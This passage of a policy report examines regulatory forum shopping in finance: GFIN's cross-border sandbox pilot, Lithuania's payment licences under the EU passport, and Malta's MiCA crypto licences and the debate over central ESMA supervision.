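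GFIN attributed many of the failures to differences in regulators' entry criteria. Some regulators accepted unlicensed firms into their sandboxes and others did not, so a firm could qualify in one country and be ineligible in the one that mattered most to it. But these differences don't explain why all 36 applicants never reached a test. Some had only an early concept and would have failed anywhere. Others wrongly expected the regulators to find local partners for them. The regulators had also underestimated the work involved, and thought afterwards that agreeing in advance on staffing and confidentiality would have prevented delays. The low numbers are good evidence that the procedure was demanding, but much weaker evidence of what a well-prepared firm could have achieved under it.

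### Shopping or market entry?

Some of the new tools could have helped a firm shop for a lenient regulator. GFIN's compendium (2020) listed all 23 regulators in one table, with a column showing which could grant certain waivers or exemptions. On the application form, a firm that could not meet a country's requirements was invited to explain why the regulator should relax them. Applicants to Hungary's central bank had to name the exact legal provision from which they wanted a temporary exemption. Many firms then listed a large number of regulators, some more than a dozen, which could look like a search for the least demanding one.

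The pilot suggests that some firms applied widely to explore new markets rather than to find lenient rules. They did so even though there was no compendium at the time and every extra country required another application. GFIN found that some of them took cross-border testing to mean an introduction to regulators in markets they might enter, and that such firms applied in many more countries than expected. A firm looking for lenient rules would surely have read the rules first, but these firms often did not know what the regulators covered. In the first cohort too, many firms that applied in a long list of countries had not prepared for those countries' criteria.

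The choice of countries also fits market entry better than sandbox shopping. Britain's FCA and the Monetary Authority of Singapore each received about 30 of the 38 applications, followed by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority with 26, Abu Dhabi with 20 and Dubai with 18. On average, each applicant named more than three of these five. Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong are large financial centres where a fintech firm would want customers whatever the sandbox was like. Australia let firms test without a licence once they had notified the regulator, yet it was not among the five most popular. The interest in Abu Dhabi and Dubai is harder to interpret, because both centres exist to attract foreign financial business, and firms might have chosen them for the market, the welcome given to foreign firms or easier terms.

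Listing many countries also made sense as a gamble. Suppose each regulator has a one in ten chance of accepting a given firm, and the firm needs two acceptances to continue. If the decisions are independent, a firm that applies to four regulators has about a 5 percent chance of getting them, and one that applies to twelve has about a 34 percent chance. The real advantage would be smaller, because a half-finished product puts off every regulator. But applying was free and most of the work went into the first country, so a firm lost little by adding more. The network did ask firms why they chose each country and whether they wanted to develop their business there, but a plausible answer was easy to write.

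None of this rules out shopping. The network did not accept requests to test in only one country, so a firm looking for one lenient sandbox could have used the compendium to choose a regulator and would have had to apply there directly. Regulators could also offer rejected applicants other support, including places in their domestic sandboxes, so a firm that listed a dozen regulators might have ended up with one easy national test. GFIN did not report which firms took up such offers or where, and that information would be better evidence about shopping than the applications are.

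### After 2022

The network seems to have let cross-border testing lapse. The FCA's page on the network, *Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN)*, mentions no round after the one that closed to applications in December 2020. The page is out of date in other respects, so it would be weak evidence alone, but there is no sign of a second cohort elsewhere. The network does not appear to have announced an end to the tests either. It may have stopped because of cost, as 23 regulators had processed 38 applications, at considerable expense to the lead regulators, and these produced two live tests.

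The members then moved on to projects that require less of firms and regulators. The FCA's *GFIN Greenwashing TechSprint* describes how 13 firms and 15 regulators spent three months in 2023 working on tools against greenwashing, the practice of exaggerating a product's environmental benefits. A firm can build a prototype with 15 regulators without qualifying for 15 sandboxes, because it isn't selling anything in their countries.

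By early 2025 the network had more than 90 members and had published a report on consumer-facing AI in finance, led by the British and Dubai regulators. The Dubai Financial Services Authority, or DFSA (2025), said when announcing the report that further collaboration would include exploring whether a "global AI sandbox" was feasible. If such a sandbox followed the terms of the first cohort, an AI company could apply to many regulators with one form but would still need separate approval from each of them.

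## Lithuania's payment licences and the EU passport

A payment company can serve the whole EU by satisfying one national regulator, whereas a firm in the global network's cross-border tests had to satisfy every regulator on its list. From 2017, a remarkable number of payment companies chose the Bank of Lithuania, the central bank of a country with fewer than three million people. The bank also ran a sandbox, so a single authority offered both a local test and a licence valid across the EU.

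### From licence to passport

The EU's revised Payment Services Directive (PSD2) covers two kinds of firm. A payment institution carries out transfers and card payments. An electronic money institution can also issue e-money, such as the balance on a prepaid card or in an app. Neither is a bank, and both need little starting capital. Most payment institutions need €20,000 to €125,000, depending on their services, and an e-money institution needs €350,000.

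An applicant submits a business plan with three years of forecasts, proof of its capital, and a description of its internal controls and safeguards against money laundering. It also names its directors and large shareholders. The authority must decide within three months of receiving a complete application. The firm must have its head office in the country that licenses it and do at least part of its payment business there. According to the European Banking Authority's *Report on the peer review on authorisation under PSD2* (2023), this rule is meant to limit supervisory arbitrage and abuse of the passport.

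Suppose a firm licensed in Lithuania wants customers in France. PSD2 sets out the steps:

1. The firm tells the Bank of Lithuania, its home authority, which services it will offer in France and whether it will use a branch or local agents.
2. The Bank has one month to pass this information to the French authority.
3. The French authority has one month to respond. It can raise concerns, especially about money laundering through a planned branch or agent. The Bank makes the decision, and owes the French authority only its reasons if it disagrees.
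4. The Bank informs the firm and the French authority of its decision within three months of the firm's notice, and the firm can then start.

Afterwards, the French authority has little control over a firm that serves French customers online. The Bank supervises the firm's capital, its protection of customers' money and, if it has no branch or agents in France, its money-laundering controls. If the French authority finds a breach, it has to tell the Bank and let the Bank deal with it. It can act itself only in an emergency that seriously threatens French customers as a group, and only with temporary measures. It has more control over branches and agents in France, which it can require to report to it and follow French money-laundering rules.

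Banka Slovenije's 31-page *List of notifications of electronic money institutions* (2026) shows how the passport works in a host country. Its entry for Syspay, a Maltese firm, gives the home authority, the services, and the two dates, in 2011 and 2013, on which Slovenia's central bank received notice. The list has no column for Slovenia's consent. Slovenia rejected all of the few applications it received in 2022–24, according to the European Banking Authority's *Peer review follow-up report on authorisation under PSD2* (2025), but foreign firms using the passport did not need its approval.

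### Rolling out the red carpet

The Bank of Lithuania had a domestic reason to attract newcomers. Marius Jurgilas, a member of its board, told Mual (2017) that three Scandinavian banks controlled 90 percent of the Lithuanian market and had no need to innovate there. The Bank therefore decided to "roll out the red carpet" for competitors. Because the market was too small to attract many of them, it also changed its rules to let firms identify customers remotely, which Jurgilas said gave them access to 450 million consumers. He said the foreign firms wanted "the backbone to Europe, to have access to the European market".

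Under its Newcomer programme, the Bank promised a preliminary answer within a week to firms already licensed in another EU country that wanted to move to Lithuania. The full licence would follow in two to six months. Jurgilas announced the offer in London after the Brexit referendum, according to *Bank of Lithuania promises fastest financial institution licence response for FinTech companies*, a notice from Invest Lithuania, the national investment agency. The Bank was thus openly inviting firms to leave another EU regulator. The Jerusalem Post's *Lithuania courts Israeli ‘fintech’ companies* reported that it also courted Israeli firms at an event in Tel Aviv.

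Besides answering firms quickly, the Bank of Lithuania let payment companies connect to the euro payment system through its own infrastructure, CENTROlink. Payment companies usually need a commercial bank to connect them, and that bank may be a competitor. CENTROlink saved firms money without the Bank relaxing any rules.

Sorainen's *Specialised bank regulation in Lithuania*, a law firm's guide, describes a commitment by the Bank of Lithuania not to fine newcomers for minor infringements during their first year. The guide is about specialised banks, which need less capital than ordinary ones. It also warns that the Bank does not tolerate "venue shopping" by applicants with no genuine interest in the Lithuanian market.

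The number of licensed firms peaked around 2021. The year-end figures below combine counts from Fintechnews Baltic's *Electronic Money and Payment Institutions Shows 20% Growth In Lithuania* (2020), the Lithuanian news site L24, and NoCash's *Payments landscape in Lithuania* (2026). The figures for new licences come from L24, Vixio's *Lithuania's Payments Sector Continues To Boom, But Big Players Dominate* (2025), and GRIP's *Electronic money and payment sector thrives in Lithuania as major players consolidate*.

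| Year | Payment and e-money institutions at year end | New licences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 115 | 28 (all fintech) |
| 2020 | about 132 | 35 (all fintech) |
| 2021 | 141 | 24 (all fintech, 11 months) |
| 2022 | 131 | not available |
| 2023 | 125 | 4 |
| 2024 | 119 | 3 |
| 2025 | 117 | 3 |

The figures for new licences in 2019–21 include crowdfunding platforms and specialised banks, so the table overstates the later fall. The European Banking Authority counted 64 authorisations of payment and e-money institutions alone in those three years, or about 21 a year, so the fall to three or four a year is still steep.

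Brexit explains much of the rise and fall. British firms were about to lose their passports, and those with customers in the EU needed a licence from a member state. Lithuania received 236 applications in 2019–21, more than twice as many as the second-placed Netherlands, but only 80 in 2022–24. The Lithuanian, Irish and Dutch authorities told the European Banking Authority that demand fell because the British firms had finished relocating.

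Most customers of fintech companies licensed in Lithuania are abroad. Invest Lithuania's *Lithuania's Fintech Overview 2025-2026* estimates that these companies serve around 40 million people in the EU. Even if every Lithuanian were a customer of three of them, Lithuanians would account for less than a quarter of that total. The estimate covers banks as well as payment firms, and there seems to be no published figure for the foreign share of payment business alone.

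### Few tests, many licences

The Bank of Lithuania opened its sandbox in October 2018, according to NoCash. Invest Lithuania said at the time that the Bank could temporarily lift some supervisory requirements for participants. The first product in the sandbox was a platform on which groups of people pool money to insure one another, L24 reported. The Bank also built a separate sandbox for blockchain products. According to the European Commission, it received 21 registrations for at most six places, including some from Belgium, Poland and Sweden.

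The Bank does not seem to have published a total for its main sandbox, so an exact comparison with licences is impossible. Only a handful of tests are known, including BR-AG's cross-border test, while the licensing department received 236 applications over three years.

The timing of Lithuania's licences does not support the argument in Emerging Europe's *Sandbox success cements Lithuania's reputation as fintech hub*, which presented the growth in licensed companies, from 87 at the end of 2018 to 113 a year later, as evidence of the sandbox's success. Walless' *As Brexit uncertainty continues, Lithuania offers safe shelter for FinTechs*, a law firm's note from April 2019, counted 35 payment and e-money licences issued since the start of 2018. The sandbox was then six months old, and licensing takes months, so many of those firms must have applied before it opened.

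The sandbox's conditions help explain the difference in demand. According to the Bank's entry in GFIN's compendium, the tested product had to be new to Lithuania's market, and the firm had to develop it further there. A licence required much less commitment to the country. L24 reported that the Bank licensed BW System OU, an e-money institution that was owned by a Japanese citizen and mainly intended to serve trade between the EU and Japan. Such a firm would have had little use for a test on Lithuanian consumers.

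The same authority offered both the sandbox and the licences, so its general reputation cannot explain the gap, and neither can the country's taxes or wages. The most obvious difference is the passport, but there are others. Many payment companies sell ordinary products that would not have qualified as innovative, and a firm that already knows its product works has no reason to test it.

### The European Banking Authority's peer review

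In January 2023 the European Banking Authority published a peer review of how national authorities handle these licences. A committee of its staff and national officials sent a questionnaire about work in 2019–21 to 29 authorities, covering every EU member state plus Norway and Liechtenstein. It followed up in writing where necessary and interviewed ten of the authorities, including Lithuania's. The findings therefore rest mainly on the authorities' own accounts, which probably makes the differences between countries look smaller than they are.

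The European Banking Authority found that the average time from application to decision ranged from four to six months in Estonia, Latvia, Slovakia and Sweden to more than 20 months in Poland. Lithuania took seven to nine months, which was also the median. The Bank of Lithuania had advertised licences in three months, "virtually the fastest turnaround in the EU" in the words of Finextra's *Bank of Lithuania releases new RegTech tool for e-licensing*, but that period started only once an application was complete. PSD2 sets the same limit for every authority, and all 29 reported meeting it. The usual cause of delay was an incomplete application, so pre-application advice may have helped firms more than a quick final decision.

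Scrutiny also differed widely, and Sweden stood out more than Lithuania. The Swedish authority did not ask applicants for financial forecasts under stress or for the CVs of the people in charge of internal controls. It also did not require any managers or staff to be present in Sweden. Lithuania's shortcomings were narrower. The Bank did not collect all the required information on certain shareholders and did not fully follow the guideline on confirming that an application was complete.

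Sweden received the third-highest number of applications, 89, but its authority said that applicants were often start-ups with no plans to operate abroad. If so, Sweden's light requirements drew few of the firms that most needed a passport. Lithuania attracted far more applicants even though its requirements were stricter.

Staffing looks like Lithuania's weakest point in the review. In 2020–21, the number of applications per full-time employee ranged from 0.67 to 14.1 across authorities, with Lithuania at the high end. An authority with that workload may be efficient, receive simple applications or read them superficially. The review's committee said it did not have enough data to tell which.

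The European Banking Authority concluded that the differing requirements made some countries "more attractive for applicants engaged in forum shopping". It was most concerned about local presence. Cyprus wanted a substantial part of senior management in the country, the Netherlands wanted at least two executives, and Lithuania required the person responsible for internal controls to be there. These requirements affect the cost of moving (c in the earlier inequality) because a firm that must relocate its directors pays much more than one that must hire a compliance officer.

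The review found that firms had an opportunity for forum shopping, but it did not measure how often they took it. It did not trace individual applicants, so it could not show whether a firm had come to Lithuania after a stricter authority turned it away. It recommended that all authorities check whether applicants had legitimate reasons for choosing their country.

By the December 2025 follow-up, every authority reported checking that a firm would be managed from its home country, but they still disagreed about what this required. Luxembourg expected at least two directors, a compliance officer and an information security officer to work there. Lithuania considered it best practice to have at least four full-time staff living locally, including a manager. Belgium, Denmark and Estonia set no specific rule on location. The European Banking Authority concluded that the risk of forum shopping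 remained.

### Fines, suspensions and lost licences

The Bank began to supervise the sector more strictly while the sector was still growing. An adviser to the Bank said in an interview summarised by NoCash that it had set up separate divisions for payment firms and for money laundering, and hired more staff for both. By December 2021, according to FF News, the Bank had revoked three licences, imposed five fines and had 18 inspections and analyses under way. Vixio counted 13 revocations in 2023 and nine in 2024, compared with seven new licences over the two years. Enforcement measures fell from 63 to 19 over the same period, although the number of inspections rose slightly. The Bank also revokes a licence when a firm gives up the business, so not every revocation is a punishment.

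AlphaPay, a British-owned payment institution formerly called NovaPay, lost its licence in July 2026. Lrytas' *LB panaikino vienos mokėjimų įstaigos licenciją* (2026) lists the Bank of Lithuania's findings. The company no longer met the requirements for internal controls and information technology, had too little capital of its own, and did not adequately protect its customers' money. It had also not submitted audited accounts for the previous year. According to LRT's *Bank of Lithuania revokes AlphaPay license, says payment co is insolvent* (2026), the Bank considered the company insolvent and planned to ask a court to declare it bankrupt.

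The failure to protect customers' money is the most serious of these findings. PSD2 requires a payment institution to keep customers' money separate from its own or to insure it, because the deposit guarantee for bank customers does not cover it. If a firm with customers in ten countries neglects this duty, people in all ten can lose money, but only the home authority can revoke the licence, which ends the passport everywhere. AlphaPay may have met the requirements at first and broken them later, so its collapse does not prove that the Bank licensed it too easily.

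Money laundering has been the more common concern. Paytend was the eighth-largest payment or e-money institution in Lithuania by volume in 2025. It lost its licence in March 2026 for breaching money-laundering rules, according to NoCash. The Bank also fined the e-money institutions Wallter and Seven Seas Europe after inspecting their money-laundering controls, according to 15min's *Lietuvos bankas nustatė pažeidimų dviejose elektroninių pinigų įstaigose*.

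In August 2026, the Bank ordered another e-money institution, Lux International Payment System, to stop serving new and existing customers before it had finished its inspection. Lrytas' *El. pinigų įstaigai* (2026) reports that the Bank suspected breaches of money-laundering law and saw serious shortcomings in the firm's operations. A home authority can therefore act quickly when it wants to. The danger under the passport is that host authorities have few ways to make an unwilling home authority act.

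The EU has started to reduce this dependence on the home authority. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt began work in July 2025, and from 2028 it is due to directly supervise about 40 high-risk financial companies and groups that operate in several member states. Even if some of Lithuania's 117 payment and e-money institutions are among them, the Bank will remain the main supervisor of nearly all the rest. Common rules against money laundering will apply from July 2027 and should leave less room for national differences.

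In November 2025, the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on payment legislation to replace PSD2. It would bring payment and e-money institutions under one licensing regime and keep the passport. In 2023, the European Banking Authority had asked for clearer rules on local presence and a common method for assessing applications. The changes it requested would do more to limit forum shopping than merging the two kinds of licence, because they would directly address the differences between national authorities.

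### Speed, competence or laxity

The Bank of Lithuania has always denied that it competed on leniency. Jurgilas told Mual that the Bank had sped up licensing "without cutting any corners". According to Baltic News' *Lietuvos bankas strengthens dialogue with fintech by introducing dedicated points of contact*, the Bank has more recently assigned contact persons to some payment firms and presented itself as a regulator that listens to the market. In Invest Lithuania's survey, fintech firms named access to the EU market, local talent and digital infrastructure as the country's main advantages. However, only 62 of 248 companies answered, and a firm that had come for lax supervision would be unlikely to admit it to a government agency.

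The approval figures are better evidence. In 2019–21, Lithuania granted 64 licences and received 236 applications, a ratio of 27 percent. The ratio was 48 percent in Sweden, 56 percent in the Netherlands and 67 percent in Germany. The comparison is rough because some of the licences went to firms that had applied before 2019. Lithuania's low ratio counts against the idea that the Bank approved almost anyone, but it might also mean that its marketing attracted many weak applicants hoping for easy approval.

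An authority that looks for serious defects early can also be both quick and strict. In 2022–24, Lithuania's average time fell to between four and six months, among the shortest in the EU. Of the applications it received in those years, it approved 11 percent and rejected 34 percent, and the applicants withdrew most of the others. In Latvia and Sweden, more than two thirds of applicants succeeded, so a firm that wanted an easy licence would have done better there, unless those countries had better applicants.

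Stricter supervision cannot explain most of the decline in applications to Lithuania. They fell by 66 percent between the two periods, but applications also fell by 71 percent in Germany and Ireland and by 79 percent in Sweden. If leniency had been the main attraction, the tightening should have driven firms to other member states, but no other country took Lithuania's place. The eight countries that received more applications than before, including Malta and Latvia, gained 55 between them, about a third of the 156 that Lithuania lost. Malta attributed part of its increase to its own promotion of fintech and its legal similarities with Britain.

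The firms already in Lithuania mostly stayed. The number of institutions fell by about a tenth between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, while the value of their payments rose by 60 percent to €166 billion. That total mainly reflects the largest firms, since Paysera and ZEN.COM alone handled about 30 percent of it, so it is weak evidence of what smaller firms did. Some newcomers bought a licensed company instead of applying for a licence. GRIP counted seven acquisitions in 2025, against three new licences, and the payment company Checkout.com entered by buying the e-money institution Blue EMI. The number of new licences therefore understates how attractive the country still is.

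On balance, the passport and the Bank's active recruitment explain Lithuania's success better than lax rules do. The evidence is weaker for 2017 and 2018, before the period the peer review covered. The Bank was then growing its fintech sector fastest and had the strongest reason to be generous. Settling the question for those years would require comparing how often the firms it licensed and similar firms licensed elsewhere later lost their licences or broke money-laundering rules. For the later period, it would help to know what happened to the roughly 70 firms that applied in 2022–24 and withdrew or were unsuccessful. If many soon obtained a licence in another member state with much the same business plan, they could serve Lithuanian customers anyway.

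## Malta's crypto licences under the EU's crypto-asset rules

Lithuania and its rivals licensed payment companies under a directive, which each member state had written into its own law, so some of the differences between authorities came from the law itself. Crypto-assets allow a cleaner comparison of authorities because the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) binds them all directly with the same text. Firms can still choose which authority applies it to them, and in 2025 several regulators began to doubt that Malta was applying it carefully enough.

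### One text, many authorities

The EU's crypto-asset regulation sets uniform rules for crypto-assets that existing financial law did not cover, according to ESMA's *Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA)*. The regulation has applied in full since 30 December 2024. A company needs a licence from a national authority to run a trading platform, exchange crypto-assets for money or hold them for customers, although certain banks and other regulated institutions only have to notify the authority.

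A crypto firm needs between €50,000 and €150,000 in starting capital, depending on its services. It must have its registered office in the country that licenses it and do at least part of its crypto business there. Its managers can run it from elsewhere in the EU, as long as at least one director lives there. PSD2 requires a payment company to have its head office in the licensing country, so in principle a crypto firm can change authorities more easily than a payment company can.

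The licence comes with a passport much like the one for payment companies. The crypto passport takes effect sooner, no later than 15 days after the firm tells its home authority which countries it wants to serve.

Before MiCA, a firm that had registered its crypto business in one member state could not use that registration to operate in the others. MiCA weakened the incentive to shop by narrowing the differences between countries' rules, but strengthened it by making one country's approval valid in all of them. Suppose lenient treatment was worth €5 million to a firm across the EU when national rules differed, and the common rules cut this to €1.5 million. Under the old system, r in the earlier inequality was close to 0, so the firm could obtain almost none of the €5 million. Under MiCA, r is 1, so it can obtain the full €1.5 million. If moving costs €1 million, the firm now has a reason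 to move that it did not have before, even though the rules differ less.

MiCA also had a transition period, during which firms already operating legally under national law could continue without a MiCA licence until 1 July 2026, unless their country set an earlier date. Member states could offer a simplified procedure to firms that already held a national licence. But the old permissions gave no access to other countries, so the first firms to get a MiCA licence had a head start throughout the EU. This made an authority that decided quickly attractive, even if it was as strict as the others.

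### The review of one Maltese licence

Malta had its own crypto law from 2018, which the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) describes as similar to MiCA. It was among the first countries to issue MiCA licences, and its speed worried other regulators. According to CoinGeek, Reuters reported in June 2025 that a senior regulatory official had asked how one of the EU's smallest countries could approve so many firms so quickly with fewer staff than its larger peers.

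In April 2025 the Board of Supervisors of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), where the heads of the national authorities vote, decided to examine how Malta had licensed and first supervised one crypto firm, according to Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations*. ESMA did not name the firm. It published a summary of what it called a fast-track peer review on 10 July. *ESMA Reviews Malta’s CASP Licensing, Flags Gaps in Crypto Oversight* (Sikder, 2025) reported that the reviewers looked at the licensing process, the treatment of governance and money-laundering risks, and the supervision that followed.

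According to BusinessNow.mt, Malta was rated as fully meeting expectations for its supervisory set-up and resources, largely meeting them for supervising the firm and using its powers, and only partially meeting them for authorising the firm. The MFSA had granted the licence while several "material issues" were still unresolved. ESMA said the process "should have been more thorough" and that the MFSA should have given itself enough time to check the firm against MiCA.

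ESMA also made recommendations to every authority licensing crypto firms. CMS's *ESMA* (2025) lists conflicts of interest, governance and dealings within the corporate group, and the design of computer systems as the areas that needed particular attention. These matter because many crypto exchanges belong to worldwide groups. The company that applies in Malta may depend on a sister company outside the EU for software, trading or the safekeeping of customers' assets. If the authority grants the licence before asking about such arrangements, the firm may already be serving customers in 29 other countries by the time it answers.

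ESMA's review found that the MFSA had good expertise and enough staff, which contradicts the simplest explanation for Malta's speed, that a small authority had too few people to examine the applications properly. Marcelin's warning about AI sandboxes rests on differences in staff and money between national authorities, but Malta's case suggests that a well-staffed authority may also decide too soon. The MFSA had time to finish its checks, because firms with a national licence could keep serving their existing market during the transition period. The pressure to hurry probably came from the value of an early passport to the firms and to a country that wanted to host them.

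MFSA (2025) welcomed the review, saying it confirmed that the authority was "largely meeting expectations" overall and supported Malta's position as a leading jurisdiction for digital assets. It also pointed to its seven years of experience with crypto firms. The overall description is a fair average of the three ratings, but Malta's lowest rating was for authorisation, and other countries have to accept its authorisation decisions.

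ESMA examined a single Maltese licence and did not review a German or Irish one in the same way. It had a reason to pick this case, so the licence may not be typical even of Malta. The European Banking Authority's review of payment licences was broader but relied mainly on self-reporting. ESMA's findings are good evidence that an authority can grant a licence too early under identical rules, but they do not show that Malta is more lenient than other member states.

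### Do crypto firms cluster in Malta?

*Germany Leads MiCA Register With 22% of CASP Entities* (Chmiel, 2026) gives the most recent detailed count, based on ESMA's register of 18 August 2026. Excluding withdrawn and duplicate records, the register contained 323 active companies, and five countries accounted for 179 of them. The table compares each country's share of these companies with its share of the EU's population, in round figures. The last column divides the number of host countries that a country's firms say they intend to serve by the number of firms.

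| Home country | Active companies | Share of companies | Share of EU population | Host countries per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 71 | 22% | 19% | 5 |
| France | 34 | 11% | 15% | 16 |
| Netherlands | 28 | 9% | 4% | 19 |
| Cyprus | 24 | 7% | 0.2% | 20 |
| Malta | 22 | 7% | 0.1% | 21 |

Malta and Cyprus have a surprisingly large share of the licences. They hold 46 between them, but would hold about one if licences were distributed by population. Italy, Spain and Poland each have fewer crypto companies than Malta. The overall concentration is unremarkable, since five countries host 55 percent of the companies and about two thirds of the EU's people live in its five most populous countries.

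Size therefore cannot explain the pattern, but existing business might. Many crypto firms were in Malta before MiCA and would naturally apply to the authority they knew. The *Study* by LegalBison, a company that helps firms obtain licences, found that trading platforms tended to go to Malta and Cyprus and traditional financial institutions to Germany. This difference would also account for the German figures, because a German bank that adds crypto trading for its own customers has little use for a passport, whereas an exchange with customers all over Europe needs one.

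Earlier registrations are a poor guide to where firms later got their licences. Coincub's *Europe Crypto Report 2026* (2026), another industry study, counted 3,167 registered crypto firms before MiCA, including more than 1,400 in Poland and around 345 in Lithuania. Together, the two countries had more than half of the registrations, but Lithuania had issued four MiCA licences by the time of the report, and Coincub described Poland as in regulatory limbo. However, registration had been much easier to get than a MiCA licence, so many of these firms may have had hardly any business to move.

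Lithuania's figure also shows that firms do not simply follow a country's reputation for welcoming fintech. Lithuania had attracted many payment companies but gained almost none of the crypto firms, although its licence carried the same EU passport as Malta's.

Existing business doesn't fully explain Malta's licences either, because it doesn't explain why the firms were there in the first place. Some may have come after 2018 because few other countries had a crypto law, and others because they expected lenient treatment. ESMA's register doesn't show which motive applied, because it doesn't record what a firm did before it applied for a licence. It also doesn't show where a firm has customers now. As Chmiel points out, the list of host countries records only where the firm intends to offer a service, and adding a country to the list is easy.

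As with Lithuania, another test is whether firms went elsewhere after scrutiny increased, here through ESMA's peer review. A table by the crypto exchange MEXC (2026) listed 13 of 204 licensed firms in Malta in May 2026, or 6.4 percent. By August, Malta had 6.8 percent of a larger total. The two counts may use different methods, but neither suggests that firms were avoiding Malta as the transition period ended. Either firms had come for other reasons, such as Malta's experience with crypto firms and its use of English, or the MFSA had not become much stricter.

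The figures show that Malta has far more crypto firms than expected for a country its size, and probably more than its earlier crypto business can explain. They give little indication of how many of those firms were looking for a lenient regulator.

### France's threat to refuse a passport

On 15 September 2025, the securities regulators of France, Austria and Italy published a joint statement on MiCA. The first months under MiCA had revealed "major differences" in how national authorities supervised crypto markets, according to Agence Europe's *Crypto-assets*. All three regulators spoke partly as host authorities, because firms they had not licensed could serve residents of their countries.

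AMF's *The French, Austrian and Italian markets authorities call for a stronger European* (2025), the French regulator's version of the statement, presents the proposals as a way to supervise crypto markets more effectively and help European firms compete. There were four:

- ESMA should directly supervise the most important crypto firms.
- Stricter rules should apply when firms in the EU use trading platforms outside it.
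- Crypto firms should have to undergo independent audits of their computer security.
- Issuers of new tokens should file their documents with ESMA through a single system.

The regulators added that without such changes they might have to take their own emergency measures, according to a CoinDesk article republished by MEXC as *France, Austria and Italy Urge Stronger EU Oversight of Crypto Markets* (2025). The French regulator, the AMF, went further, suggesting it might refuse to accept a licence from another member state.

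MiCA does not allow a host authority to do this when a firm first arrives. France cannot legislate its way around the passport either, because a regulation takes precedence over national law. But the AMF could try to exclude a firm later under Article 102, which sets out a procedure for "precautionary measures":

1. The host authority must have clear and demonstrable grounds for suspecting irregularities in the firm's activities. It reports them to the home authority and to ESMA.
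2. The home authority has an opportunity to deal with the problem.
3. If the irregularities persist and amount to a breach of MiCA, the host authority can act to protect customers, after informing the home authority and ESMA. It can bar the firm from doing further business in the host country.
4. If the home authority objects, it can take the dispute to ESMA, which has the power to settle it with a binding decision.

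These powers go further than PSD2's temporary emergency measures, but they are much weaker than the veto the AMF seemed to have in mind. A hurried decision by the MFSA is not in itself an irregularity in the firm's activities, so the AMF would need evidence about how the firm was run. It would also have to act against each firm separately, and each could keep its French customers while Malta considered the complaint. The AMF does not appear to have carried out its threat.

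Some people in Malta doubted the three regulators' motives. In Podoprikhina's *MiCA drama*, a lawyer at the Maltese firm WH Partners argues that the dispute is not really about protecting investors, since one law already applies in all 27 member states. Her firm has an interest in Malta's appeal to crypto companies, and the peer review counts fairly directly against her argument, because ESMA found a weakness in how an authority had applied that law. But she has a point about rivalry, since France also licenses crypto firms and would gain if companies thought a Maltese licence might not be accepted there.

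Rivalry explains Austria's position less well. Austria wanted ESMA to take over supervision of the biggest firms, which could well include some of its own, so it stood to lose business. It is still an awkward critic of lenient licensing. *Vienna as a MiCA hub*, published by FinTelegram, a site that campaigns against financial misconduct, criticises Austria for licensing the large exchanges Bybit and KuCoin and compares its approach to Malta's.

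### The proposal to supervise crypto firms centrally

On 4 December 2025, less than a year after MiCA had begun to apply in full, the European Commission went further than the three regulators had asked and proposed to transfer the supervision of all licensed crypto firms to ESMA, not just the largest. According to William Fry's *European Commission adopts significant capital market integration and supervisory convergence package*, the Commission considered that fragmented national supervision caused inconsistency and complexity, which hindered cross-border business. Banks and other institutions that offer crypto services without a separate MiCA licence would stay with their national authorities. They would move to ESMA if crypto became their main activity, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level* (2025).

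The Commission also wanted to give ESMA a version of the power that France had threatened to use. According to Bird & Bird's *European Commission introduces Market Integration and Supervision Package*, the proposal would let ESMA suspend a financial firm's right to serve other countries if the firm had seriously broken EU law, and require a national authority to correct serious failings in its supervision. Host countries could then turn to ESMA as well as the home authority, without each deciding for itself which licences to honour.

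MiCA replaced national rules with a single set, which made it possible to compare how authorities applied the same rule. Every host country had a reason to care about the differences, because the passport lets firms licensed elsewhere in the EU operate there. Dissatisfied host countries could not impose stricter rules of their own. Instead, within a few months, the regulators of France, Austria and Italy complained, threatened to break the single market and asked for a common supervisor. Uneven supervision does not always lead this far. The European Banking Authority found similar differences in payment licences, but the EU's planned replacement for PSD2 still leaves home authorities mainly responsible for supervising those firms.

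Malta's case was only part of the reason for the proposal. The Commission included crypto firms in a large package that would also give ESMA power over major trading venues, clearing houses and securities depositories. Still, the regulators' complaints must have made it easier to argue for including crypto firms.

ESMA (2025) welcomed the proposal, which would greatly increase its powers, and said it could draw on almost 15 years of directly supervising parts of the capital markets. Malta opposed it. The MFSA argued for "supervisory convergence", in which national authorities keep their powers and agree on how to use them, and defended national supervision as efficient, legally certain and good for competitiveness. Malta's position is partly persuasive, because an authority that has dealt with crypto firms since 2018 knows things about them that ESMA would have to learn, and changing supervisors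 so soon after MiCA took effect would force firms to start again with new officials. But convergence is weak on timing, because ESMA's peer review came after Malta had issued the licence, and ESMA could recommend changes but not withdraw it.

Luxembourg, a large financial centre with its own regulator, had also resisted giving ESMA more direct control. Tageblatt's *Kapitalmarktunion* (2026) reported that EU finance ministers agreed on 9 October 2026 to a compromise that Luxembourg's finance minister, Gilles Roth, could accept. The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026) reported that only the most significant cross-border crypto firms would move under ESMA's direct control immediately. This is close to what the French, Austrian and Italian regulators had originally requested.

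CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026) reported that the European Central Bank supported central supervision in its financial stability review of 18 November. On 7 December, the European Parliament's economic committee voted 38 to 8 for a position that would also put significant crypto firms under ESMA's supervision. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026) reports that national authorities would keep some of their duties while ESMA builds capacity. The Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the final law, so Malta still supervises every firm it has licensed.

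Both institutions have dropped the idea of moving every crypto firm at once, so which firms move will depend largely on how they define a significant one. MiCA already calls a firm significant if it averages at least 15 million active users in the EU over a year, but leaves it under its home authority. A threshold that high would probably leave most of Malta's 22 companies with the MFSA. If lawmakers counted host countries instead, many more of them would come under ESMA, including small firms that had listed all 29 only because they were allowed to. A firm just below either threshold could still choose its authority, and would have a new reason to stay small or list fewer countries.

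## National AI sandboxes under the AI Act

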